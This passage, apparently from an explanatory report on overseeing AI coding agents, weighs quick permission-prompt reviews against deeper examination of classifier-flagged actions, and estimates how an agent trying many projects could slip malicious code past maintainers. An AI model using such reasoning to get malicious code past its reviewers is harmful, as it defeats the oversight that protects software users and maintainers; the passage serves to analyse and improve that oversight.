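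These differences suggest using the same human time in another way. A developer who spends six seconds on each of 300 commands uses half an hour. The same half hour would allow five minutes on each of six actions that the classifier or a fixed rule had flagged as risky. Suppose a five-minute examination, with the relevant files and a safe place to test the action, detects half of the dangers it covers. This approach would then beat the 5.2% conditional catch rate if the six actions included just over a tenth of the dangers that the classifier would otherwise have let through.

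Even good reviewers would be less reliable against repeated attempts. Security researcher Piergiorgio Ladisa told Reuters that autonomous agents could greatly increase the number of attempts to slip malicious code into software. If each project's maintainers had an independent 90% chance of catching an attempt, an agent that tried 20 projects would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once. Maintainers who received hundreds of plausible contributions from agents would also have less time for each, and their work would begin to resemble answering permission prompts.
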